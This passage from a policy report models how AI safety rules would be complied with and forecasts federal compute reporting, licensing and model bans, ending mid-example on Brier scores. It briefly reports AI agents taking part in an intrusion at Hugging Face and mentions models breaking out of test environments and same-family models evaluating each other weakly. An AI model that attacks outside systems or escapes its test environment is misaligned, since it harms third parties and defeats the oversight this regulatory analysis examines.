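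Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) has since moved both timetables up to 2027. In November, his administration recommended mandatory independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A new bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The first clause for a forecaster to check is the one on who picks the auditors.

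Two developers already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI then announced agreements covering four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

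| Safeguard | Gujarat experiment | Evaluators inside the labs | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | Yes, at random | No | No |
| A central fund pays | Yes | No | No |
| Others repeat part of the work | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| The audit is compulsory | Yes | No | No |
| Access | Visits to the plant | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; agreed scope at OpenAI | Left to the parties |

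Inside access is an advance because an evaluator may see tests that a developer began and then abandoned. METR has also shown it will criticise its host, as it did over Anthropic's risk report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its November assessment, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take more of METR's conclusion on trust.

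Evaluators can depend on a developer even when it pays them no fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. Few non-profit groups could have bought those credits themselves.

Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would be awkward because there are about five frontier developers and few qualified evaluators. A state could let each developer reject one name on a shortlist, then choose at random from the rest. Developers would still object to strangers seeing their trade secrets, which could lose a bill votes.

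### Penalties that rise in steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. The regulator returns to persuasion when the company cooperates. The threat of losing its licence gives a company reason to cooperate at the persuasion stage, and companies that make honest mistakes face little penalty.

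The US air pollution research described earlier supports treating repeat offenders more harshly, but direct tests of the full theory are less encouraging. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, studied Australian businesses' dealings with the competition regulator and found only limited support for the theory. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive Regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors differed over how strict to be, and that businesses often saw inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be.

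Escalating penalties work well for a late report or an incomplete safety framework, which the company can fix. They work much less well for a skipped safety test, because the model may be in use before the regulator goes beyond a first warning letter. A rule can address this by listing breaches that bring a severe penalty immediately, such as concealing a serious incident.

California also lacks a severe penalty to use as a last resort. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The office is therefore likely to persuade companies less effectively than the European Commission, which can order a model off the market.

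### Lower penalties for companies that confess

A regulator can learn about hidden breaches by charging less for those that companies report themselves. A company saves money by confessing when

R + B < p × (F + B)

R is the reduced fine, B is the cost of bad publicity, p is the chance of discovery and F is the full fine. With a $90 million fine, $5 million of bad publicity and a 10 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the breach costs an expected $9.5 million. The company should confess if the reduced fine is below $4.5 million.

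With California's maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the breach costs an expected $600,000. Confessing costs $5 million in bad publicity even if the state waives the fine. Leniency would work there only if the chance of discovery were above 83 per cent, or if the state kept the reports confidential. US pilots, for example, can report unintentional errors to a confidential system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty from aviation regulators, though the system doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

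The best evidence for leniency concerns price-fixing. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that discoveries of US cartels rose after a new leniency programme began and later fell below their earlier level, which suggests that the programme first exposed cartels and then deterred them. But cartel members race to confess before their partners do, and a developer that hides an incident may have no such partner. An evaluator or employee who knows about the incident could create similar pressure.

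Companies may also report only trivial breaches. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations US companies disclosed under an environmental leniency policy tended to be minor. If self-reports jumped after an AI regulator offered leniency, the regulator would therefore learn little from the increase until it had sorted the reports by seriousness.

### Employees who report breaches

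Employees can reveal breaches that an inspector would never find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers to make AI developers more transparent, and SB 53 gives them some protection.

Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, such as a false statement about safety or a missing incident report. Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief the board every quarter.

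LawAI finds several gaps in the law's whistleblower protections. They exclude contractors, whom developers often use to test models. They cover reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expects 20 deaths would therefore be taking a legal risk by reporting the danger. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue.

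The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in the last weeks before the bill passed in 2025. A campaigner whose group co-sponsored the bill said that companies had worried about bad publicity and trade secrets. The newspaper's comparison with other industries lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. That is too harsh, because the law does protect employees responsible for handling catastrophic risks when they warn of a future catastrophe.

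Observers disagree about how much the gaps matter. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that the law's unclear remedies will make lawsuits long and expensive. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, rates the protection as relatively good and considers improving it a low priority. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably care more about the cost of a lawsuit than about the statute's overall quality.

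A dispute at OpenAI shows another gap. Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company dismissed the three in October for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

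Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. Either way, SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic danger made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not those made to an outside evaluator. An evaluator working inside a lab depends on staff who talk freely, and the three researchers said they feared that the episode had discouraged open disagreement. Extending the protection to warnings made to accredited evaluators would be an easy improvement.

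Rewards can offset some of the risk that whistleblowing poses to an employee's career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where federal law offers rewards, than in other industries.

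A reward of 30 per cent of the fine would be worth at most $300,000 for a single violation in California, which may not persuade an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares to report it. A reward of 10 per cent of a $900 million European fine would be worth $90 million. Rewards that large would also attract weak claims, and companies would fight them hard.

### Thresholds that are harder to dodge

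Splitting a threshold into steps weakens the incentive to stay just below it. Suppose crossing 10^26 operations triggers duties that cost $40 million. A developer that stays just below the threshold saves the full $40 million, but if the same duties were split into four equal steps, staying below any one step would save only $10 million. The FRONTIER Act uses such steps, based on revenue and spending.

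A rule with two thresholds, such as 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, is easier to avoid if it covers only models that exceed both than if it covers models that exceed either, because a company can escape by staying below just one. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If that cost halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million in 2026 and fall outside the rule. That would spare smaller companies and reduce their opposition, but the model would be just as dangerous.

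Another option is to cover companies by their total spending on AI research and computing. This would include a company that builds a strong model by distillation or uses more computation on each answer. Accountants can also check spending more easily than outsiders can check training compute. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known companies above SB 53's compute threshold. A spending rule needs to combine the spending of related companies, or a developer could avoid the rule by splitting into several companies.

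Thresholds also need to change as the technology does. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Bommasani and colleagues recommend being ready to replace the measure as well as the number. However, each update gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule, and a company planning a training run needs to know whether the rule will cover it. Announcing changes a year ahead would help companies plan.

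Reports from cloud providers can expose developers' false compute reports, much as employers' wage reports expose false tax returns. But a developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers. Each would see 4 × 10^25, so providers with a reporting threshold of 10^26 would report nothing. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25, all three would report, and the regulator could detect the full run if it could match the customer's identity across the reports. The lower threshold would also cover many innocent customers, who might object to the loss of privacy.

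### Start dates, expiry dates and safe harbours

A phase-in period gives companies time to prepare. Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year, every model needs an audit, and four qualified teams can each complete four audits a year. The teams could do 16 of the 30 audits. If the audit requirement took effect immediately, developers would have to delay the other 14 models or break the rule, even if they were willing to comply.

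A long phase-in also gives opponents time to sue or lobby, as they did in Colorado, and people tend to resent a planned rule more than one already in force. It therefore makes sense to introduce cheap duties such as registration quickly and allow more time for audits. Starting with the largest developers would also match the amount of audit work to the number of auditors.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This can win over people who fear a permanent mistake, but companies invest less in compliance as the date approaches. A $20 million monitoring system that saves a company $5 million a year in expected penalties takes four years to pay for itself. Under a five-year rule, the company would buy it only in the first year. Doubt about a rule's future can also increase reactance. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force avoids both problems,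 though it reassures sceptics less.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows an approved standard. It makes the rule more predictable and gives companies a reason to take part. But companies may do only what the standard says, even after new models have made it out of date. SB 813 offers weaker protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, so a court can look beyond it. Tech trade associations opposed even this voluntary scheme, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

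Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test a model in good faith. This protection could raise the chance that someone finds a breach.

### Letting AI do some of the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will increasingly be able to run safety tests, watch for incidents and write the required reports. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would help small companies most, because they can least afford compliance staff.

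Faster testing could also reduce evasion without a larger fine or more inspectors. In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping a month of tests. If automation cut the tests to ten days, the developer would gain only about $33 million by skipping them. With a $900 million fine, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 11 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Some of the burden of compliance would remain. AI agents can't guard a data centre in person or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights, and some tests need human judgement.

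The trigger would also leave a gap in protection if models became dangerous before they became good at compliance work. Developers would have a reason to argue that the tools weren't ready, so the law would need to name someone else to decide when they were. A model may also be bad at evaluating models from its own family. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Human checks on a random sample of automated tests would reduce this risk but add back some of the cost.

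### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A safety rule can backfire if it covers only the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two companies. One, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for users such as hospitals. Each can invest in performance and safety, and they share the revenue.

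The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The generalist then invests, knowing what the specialist will have to do. Finally, the specialist builds on the generalist's work and sells the product, or gives up if it would lose money.

In the simplest example, the companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the final product earns one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. From safety, the generalist makes

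0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The generalist then earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than before, and total safety falls to 0.4.

The table applies the same calculation to other minimums.

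| Minimum for the generalist | Minimum for the final product | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The rule backfires when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. In the last row, both companies also make more from safety than they would without a rule, 0.21 each. Each wants the other to invest more but can't rely on a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding.

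Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs follow this kind of squared formula and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. A rule that covers only the generalist never backfires. In simulations, some weak rules still backfired when the companies could renegotiate how they shared revenue.

The result depends on the specialist being able and willing to make up whatever safety the generalist leaves out. A hospital software firm may be able to add checks on medical advice, but it probably can't repair a base model that helps people make weapons. The result also depends on strict penalties, because the generalist would have less reason to cut back on safety if the specialist could ignore the rule. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a real AI market.

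The frontier laws in California, New York and Europe place their main duties on developers, so this kind of backfiring is unlikely there. The risk is greater under rules like New York City's hiring law, which binds employers but not the software vendors. Weak enforcement of that law may have limited the effect.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgements. "Strong" means good evidence from real behaviour in another field, because none of these features has been tested well on frontier developers.

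| Feature | Effect on evasion | Effect on backlash | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body assigns and pays auditors | Lower | Higher, over trade secrets | Medium | Strong, but from one experiment |
| Penalties that rise in steps | Lower for repeated breaches | Lower | Low | Moderate and mixed |
| Leniency for confessions | Lower if hiding is risky | Lower | Low | Moderate for cartels, weak elsewhere |
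| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Lower | Higher among companies | Low | Moderate |
| Thresholds in steps, or joined by "or" | Lower | Higher if they cover more companies | Low to medium | Weak |
| Reports from cloud providers | Lower | Higher, over privacy | Medium | Strong in tax, untested for compute |
| Phase-in period | Little change | Lower or higher, depending on length | Low | Weak |
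| Sunset clause | Higher near the expiry date | Lower at first | Low | Weak |
| Safe harbour | Lower, but more token compliance | Lower | Low | Weak |
| Automated compliance | Lower if tests get faster | Lower | Falls over time | Weak |
| Minimums for both developers and deployers | Less shifting of work to deployers | Higher | High | Theory only |

Consulting companies and compensating those who lose most may also reduce backlash, though each has its own limits.

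The features overlap, so their effects don't simply add up. If evaluators, cloud reports and whistleblowers would independently catch 20, 15 and 10 per cent of breaches, the chance that at least one catches a given breach is

1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 39 per cent, not 45.

The starting range for a large developer's compliance with its specific commitments is 65 to 85 per cent. A forecaster might raise it by five to ten points if a public body assigns and checks the auditors, but would raise it by only one or two if the audits were voluntary and the developer picked the firm.

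The main conflict is that provisions that prevent evasion can make a rule harder to pass. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later State Assembly analysis. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

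Suppose a bill without compulsory audits has an 80 per cent chance of passing and surviving, and developers would then keep 70 per cent of their commitments. With audits, they would keep 85 per cent. If they would keep none without a law, the expected share kept under the weaker bill is 56 per cent (0.80 × 0.70), and the stronger bill would be better only if its chance of passing and surviving were above 66 per cent (0.56 / 0.85). But developers would keep some commitments without any law, which favours the stronger bill. If they would keep 60 per cent anyway, the weaker bill adds an expected 8 percentage points (0.80 × 10). The stronger bill would add 25 points if it passed and survived, so it needs only a 32 per cent chance of doing so to match the weaker one.

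## Worked forecasts for three AI rules

To predict what a proposed AI rule will achieve, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is to pass and to survive in its original form, how many of the important models it will cover, and how many developers will obey it. The three forecasts below do this for rules that the US Congress or president might impose, using information available in early December 2026.

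The procedure is the same each time:

1. Write a question that two strangers would resolve the same way, with a date and a source for the answer.
2. Take a starting rate from past cases.
3. Turn the rate into odds, multiply the odds for each way in which the new case differs, and turn the result back into a probability.
4. Multiply the separate probabilities and shares together.
5. Change one input at a time to see which matters most.

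A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o). Multiplying the odds, rather than adding points to the probability, keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent. Adding ten points to a 95 per cent chance would give 105 per cent, but doubling its odds from 19 to 38 gives about 97 per cent.

### The chance that Congress acts

Compute reporting and licensing would both need a new law to last beyond one president. The first question is therefore whether a federal law placing safety duties on frontier developers will be enacted by 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends.

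Bills expire with each Congress, so any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 has to be reintroduced. LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act at "25% progression" while it was still in a House committee. That percentage marks the stage a bill has reached and doesn't estimate its chance of passing.

Senators have proposed oversight of advanced AI since 2023, when a framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal called for an independent licensing body. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, describes another framework that covered hardware, development and deployment. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023 and 2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office. None of these proposals became law, and neither have any of the 2025 and 2026 bills.

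The roughly ten proposals, none of which has passed, were alternatives to one another, and a Congress that passed one would hardly need the rest. For a question about any such law, it is therefore better to count Congresses than proposals. Two Congresses have sat since 2023 without passing one (the second has a few weeks left), so Laplace's rule gives 1 / 4, or 25 per cent. Counting proposals would give 1 / 12, or 8 per cent. Counting every AI bill would be worse than either, because Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists bills on copyright subpoenas and scam advertisements.

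A new law is more likely to pass now than when those Congresses began. AI agents have broken into outside companies, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that when the parties cooperate, it is usually in response to a crisis. Democrats will also control the next Congress, and the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Together, these changes might double the odds that a law passes.

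Multiplying the odds by 0.75 allows for a possible veto by President Trump. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, although his administration has since pressed developers to hire auditors. The starting rate already reflects the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which applied to both earlier Congresses, so that requirement needs no adjustment.

The odds are (1 / 3) × 2 × 0.75 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33 per cent. The starting rate is based on evidence from only two cases, and both multipliers are judgements. A range of 20 to 50 per cent is fair.

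### A federal compute-reporting duty

Not every safety law would include compute reporting. Senator Mark Warner's bill defines frontier models by what they can do and sets no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. If three-quarters of the laws that might pass would require compute reports, the chance of a compute-reporting requirement is 0.33 × 0.75, or about 25 per cent.

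If that happens, the compliance question is whether a given frontier developer will report every training run above 10^26 operations on time in the first year after the duty's scheduled start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would judge this better than the Commerce Department, since New York City missed most of the problems that state auditors found under its hiring law. If the Office publishes no audit within three years, the question is void.

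The starting rate is 90 per cent, the middle of the earlier range for large developers that have to publish a document.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of 90% | | 9.0 | Evidence from companies' publication record |
| Cloud providers also know roughly how much compute the developer used | 1.5 | 13.5 | Direction from tax evidence; size is a judgement |
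| The public can't see that a confidential report is missing | 0.6 | 8.1 | Direction from the White House commitments; size is a judgement |
| Developers may dispute what counts towards the total | 0.8 | 6.5 | Judgement |

Odds of 6.5 to 1 are a probability of 6.5 / 7.5, or 87 per cent. This has to be reduced slightly because a developer that reports on time might give a deliberately false total. If the chance of that is 3 per cent, the middle of the earlier range, the probability of compliance is 0.87 × 0.97, or 84 per cent. It would be about 70 per cent with the least favourable starting rate and multipliers, and about 94 per cent with the most favourable.

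The next input is coverage. Suppose US companies train 20 models that year as capable as the previous year's frontier models. Distillation or better algorithms will keep some of them below 10^26 operations, so the rule might cover 16, or 80 per cent.

The last question is whether the law will survive. The ranges for fights over state disclosure laws imply a 55 per cent chance that it avoids delay, dilution, injunction and repeal. A federal law has no higher law to override it, which improves its chances, but it depends on an agency to settle the details. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. These two considerations roughly cancel out, so the estimate stays at 55 per cent.

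The expected share of the 20 models that the government learns about on time and truthfully is therefore

0.25 × 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.84 = 9 per cent.

This estimate assumes that a delayed or weakened duty would produce no reports, which is slightly pessimistic. If Congress passes the law, the first factor becomes one and the expected share rises to 37 per cent.

A result near the 9 per cent average is very unlikely. There is an 86 per cent chance that no intact duty exists that year, so the government receives no reports under it. There is a 14 per cent chance that the duty is intact, in which case the government should learn about roughly 13 of the 20 models. A minister deciding whether to set up an office to read the reports needs to know about these two cases more than the average.

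The table shows what happens when one input moves across its range and the others stay put.

| Input | Central estimate | Range | Expected share reported | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the duty | 25% | 15–40% | 6–15% | Judgement, starting from two Congresses |
| The duty starts on time and intact | 55% | 43–70% | 7–12% | Judgement, from seven fights over AI rules |
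| The rule covers the model | 80% | 60–95% | 7–11% | Judgement |
| The developer reports fully and truthfully | 84% | 70–94% | 8–10% | Evidence for the start, judgement for the rest |

Compliance took the most work to estimate but affects the forecast least. The forecast multiplies its inputs, so an input's effect depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range, which is 2.7 for passage and 1.3 for compliance. Another day of work would therefore be most useful on whether Congress will pass the law. If the law passed, the passage row would drop out, and survival and coverage would matter most.

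The 84 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act require no harm, and it reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of a test environment. Developers would have to report many more incidents than under California's law, so they could miss more reports, and some of the incidents would be easy to hide.

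### A licensing regime like the MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before the Congress ends, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. The question is "Will a federal statute that requires government approval before a developer releases an advanced AI model become law by 3 January 2029?"

The question needs the word "statute" because some people would say that "Will the United States license frontier models?" has already resolved as yes. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the administration's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a de facto licensing scheme.

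Licensing proposals predate the MONITOR Act. They include the 2023 framework and a plan by Senators Young and Cantwell, reported in IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal then introduced a bill that would require developers to go through a federal evaluation programme before selling an advanced model, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill went to committee in September 2025, and a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote.

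Other bills would not require approval. Warner's would give the government access to models before release but no power to hold them back. The Senate draft that Stan described would let officials block a model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Legislators who want a compromise therefore have several options milder than licensing. If one law in five would include licensing, which is a judgement, the chance of a licensing requirement is 0.33 × 0.20, or 7 per cent, with a range of 3 to 12.

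If licensing becomes law, the next question is "Will any US frontier developer release a covered model to the public without a licence in the first year?" Forecasters could resolve it by comparing the regulator's list of licences with the developers' announcements.

The best starting rate is 75 per cent, the middle of the range for keeping a specific commitment, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Many of those commitments were hard for outsiders to check, but nobody can hide a public release, which might multiply the odds by 10. Waiting for approval is a burden on developers, which might multiply the odds by 0.7. The result is 3 × 10 × 0.7 = 21, or a 95 per cent chance that each developer complies.

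The fine gets no weight in this estimate. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegiSletter's *S. 2938* (2025). In the earlier example, releasing a month early was worth $100 million, or about $3.3 million a day, so a developer paying the minimum fine would still profit. The near certainty that officials would notice on the first day and go to court should stop the developer.

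With five developers, the chance of at least one unlicensed public release is 5 to 20 per cent, depending on how closely their decisions are linked.

A law that also required a licence for internal use would do much worse. Internal use is easy to conceal, so the visibility multiplier no longer applies and a further multiplier of 0.7 seems right. That gives odds of 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 1.5, or 60 per cent.

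Models might go untested even if every developer complies with the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed federal framework in which developers may release a model if CAISI, the federal testing centre, misses its deadline. Suppose a licensing law has the same provision, developers submit 20 models a year, and CAISI can finish testing only ten. Developers would release the other ten untested and still comply with the law. Without automatic approval, those ten would have to wait, and their developers would start lobbying.

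| Input | Estimate | Range | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing statute passes | 7% | 3–12% | Judgement, starting from two Congresses |
| It starts on time and intact | 35% | 19–50% | Judgement, from the ranges for stricter state laws |
| A developer waits for approval before public release | 95% | 90–98% | Evidence for the start, judgement for the rest |
| The regulator finishes its tests | 50% | 25–80% | Judgement |

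If the statute passes, the expected share of new frontier models that the government has fully tested before release is 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.50, or 17 per cent. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't pass, the share is about 1 per cent. After passage, the regulator's capacity has the widest range. Raising it from 25 to 80 per cent increases the share tested from 8 to 27 per cent, while varying developers' compliance across its whole range changes the share by less than two points. Campaigners who want licensing to work should therefore probably argue for a larger CAISI budget before tougher penalties.

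### A ban on one widely used model

The president may not need Congress for a ban, because the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline in June. A pending bill from Representative Ted Lieu would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

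The probability of a ban depends on how the forecast question defines one. June's order covered only foreign nationals. If a ban must bar the whole public from a widely used model, none occurred in the four years from 2023 to 2026, and Laplace's rule gives 1 / 6, or 17 per cent, for 2027. If June's order counts, the rule gives 2 / 6, or 33 per cent.

For users, the question is "Eight weeks after the order takes effect, what share of the model's former weekly users in the United States used it in the past week?" The best source would be a survey that recruited its panel before the ban, because people who join afterwards may misremember what they used or not want to admit to getting around a government order.

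If the order blocks the service by location and good rivals remain legal, the earlier estimate is that 14 per cent of users would still reach it. That estimate assumes the ban lasts, but the bans on ChatGPT in Italy and on Fable 5 both ended within about a month.

Neither of the two cases produced a ban that lasted eight weeks, which gives a starting rate of 1 / 4 for such a ban, or odds of 1 to 3. Italy's dispute was about privacy, which OpenAI could address fairly quickly. A dangerous ability may take much longer to remove, so it seems reasonable to triple the odds to 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance.

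| Input | Estimate | Range | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider obeys within a week | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Judgement: refusal would be public |
| Ban still in force after eight weeks | 50% | 30–75% | Weak evidence from two bans, then judgement |
| Users who reach the model during the ban | 14% | 5–25% | Evidence from other services, adjusted by judgement |
| Users who return once the ban ends | 85% | 70–95% | Judgement |

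Treating the provider's obedience as certain, the expected share using the model after eight weeks is

0.50 × 0.14 + 0.50 × 0.85 = about 50 per cent.

Again, the average describes neither case, so the forecast should give two equally likely outcomes, about 14 per cent and about 85 per cent.

The expected share depends most on the length of the ban. Varying the length across its range changes the share from 64 per cent to 32, whereas varying circumvention, the subject of most news about bans, across its range changes it only from 45 to 55. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days, before the eight weeks were up. A forecaster should check on day 46 whether the Commerce Secretary had issued a final order, and replace the 50 per cent with a figure close to zero or 90.

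### Early indicators

A new bill is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, the same day Warner introduced a bill. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but its sponsors had started work on it before the attack.

Committee approval is stronger evidence, but not by much. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, partly because the House was about to leave for six weeks of campaigning. A scheduled vote would be much stronger evidence.

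The multipliers below are all judgements.

| Observation | Forecast it changes | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both parties reintroduce a safety bill early in 2027 | Congress passes a safety law | 1.2 |
| A committee approves it | Congress passes a safety law | 1.5 |
| Senate leaders schedule a floor vote | Congress passes a safety law | 3 |
| The president promises a veto | Congress passes a safety law | 0.3 |
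| The Commerce Department misses a deadline for writing the rules | Reporting starts on time and intact | 0.5 |
| A court quickly agrees to hear the provider's challenge | Ban lasts eight weeks | 0.7 |

If Senate leaders scheduled a vote, the odds of a safety law would triple from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability would rise from 33 to 60 per cent. The calculation should then omit the committee's multiplier, because a bill that reaches the floor has usually been through a committee, and the multiplier of 3 for a scheduled vote already includes that effect.

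The deadline row may be the first to matter after a law passes. The July FRONTIER Act would give the new regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. If a reporting law had a similar deadline and the department missed it, the chance that the duty would start on time and intact would fall from 55 to 38 per cent.

### How well people forecast behaviour

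Researchers have tested forecasts of human behaviour more often than forecasts of regulation. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than the forecasts of 96 per cent of the individual experts. Senior and much-cited academics did no better than the rest. It is therefore better to average separate estimates from several people than to rely on the most eminent one.

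Predicting social change over months is harder. Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments on subjects such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming the future would resemble the past average. Teams did better when they knew the subject, used simple models and relied on earlier data. These results give some support for starting with a base rate and a reason to distrust forecasts with many adjustments.

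Published experiments can also overstate effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges (small changes such as a reworded letter) in academic journals with all the trials run by two large US nudge units. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials. The paper attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples.

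How far to discount an effect from the compliance literature depends on the study, so dividing every effect by six would be a mistake. The Danish tax experiment deserves a smaller discount because it was very large and US audits show the same pattern. But a small study of students' attitudes to speed limits deserves a heavy discount. If such a study suggested that a politely worded order would raise compliance by nine points, one or two points would be a better input to the forecast.

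None of these tests involved five companies that can sue the forecaster's subject out of existence. Accuracy on AI rules could well be worse.

Forecasters can usefully check their own estimates against public ones. Sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket carry questions on AI legislation, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts since 2025, mostly about AI's progress and effects. Comparing the numbers requires reading each question's resolution terms. A market on "any federal AI law" might resolve as yes because of a law on deepfakes, so a price of 60 per cent there would be compatible with a 7 per cent chance of licensing.

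### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

Suppose a compute-reporting law passes, and four of five developers report on time. A forecaster who gave each an 87 per cent chance scores

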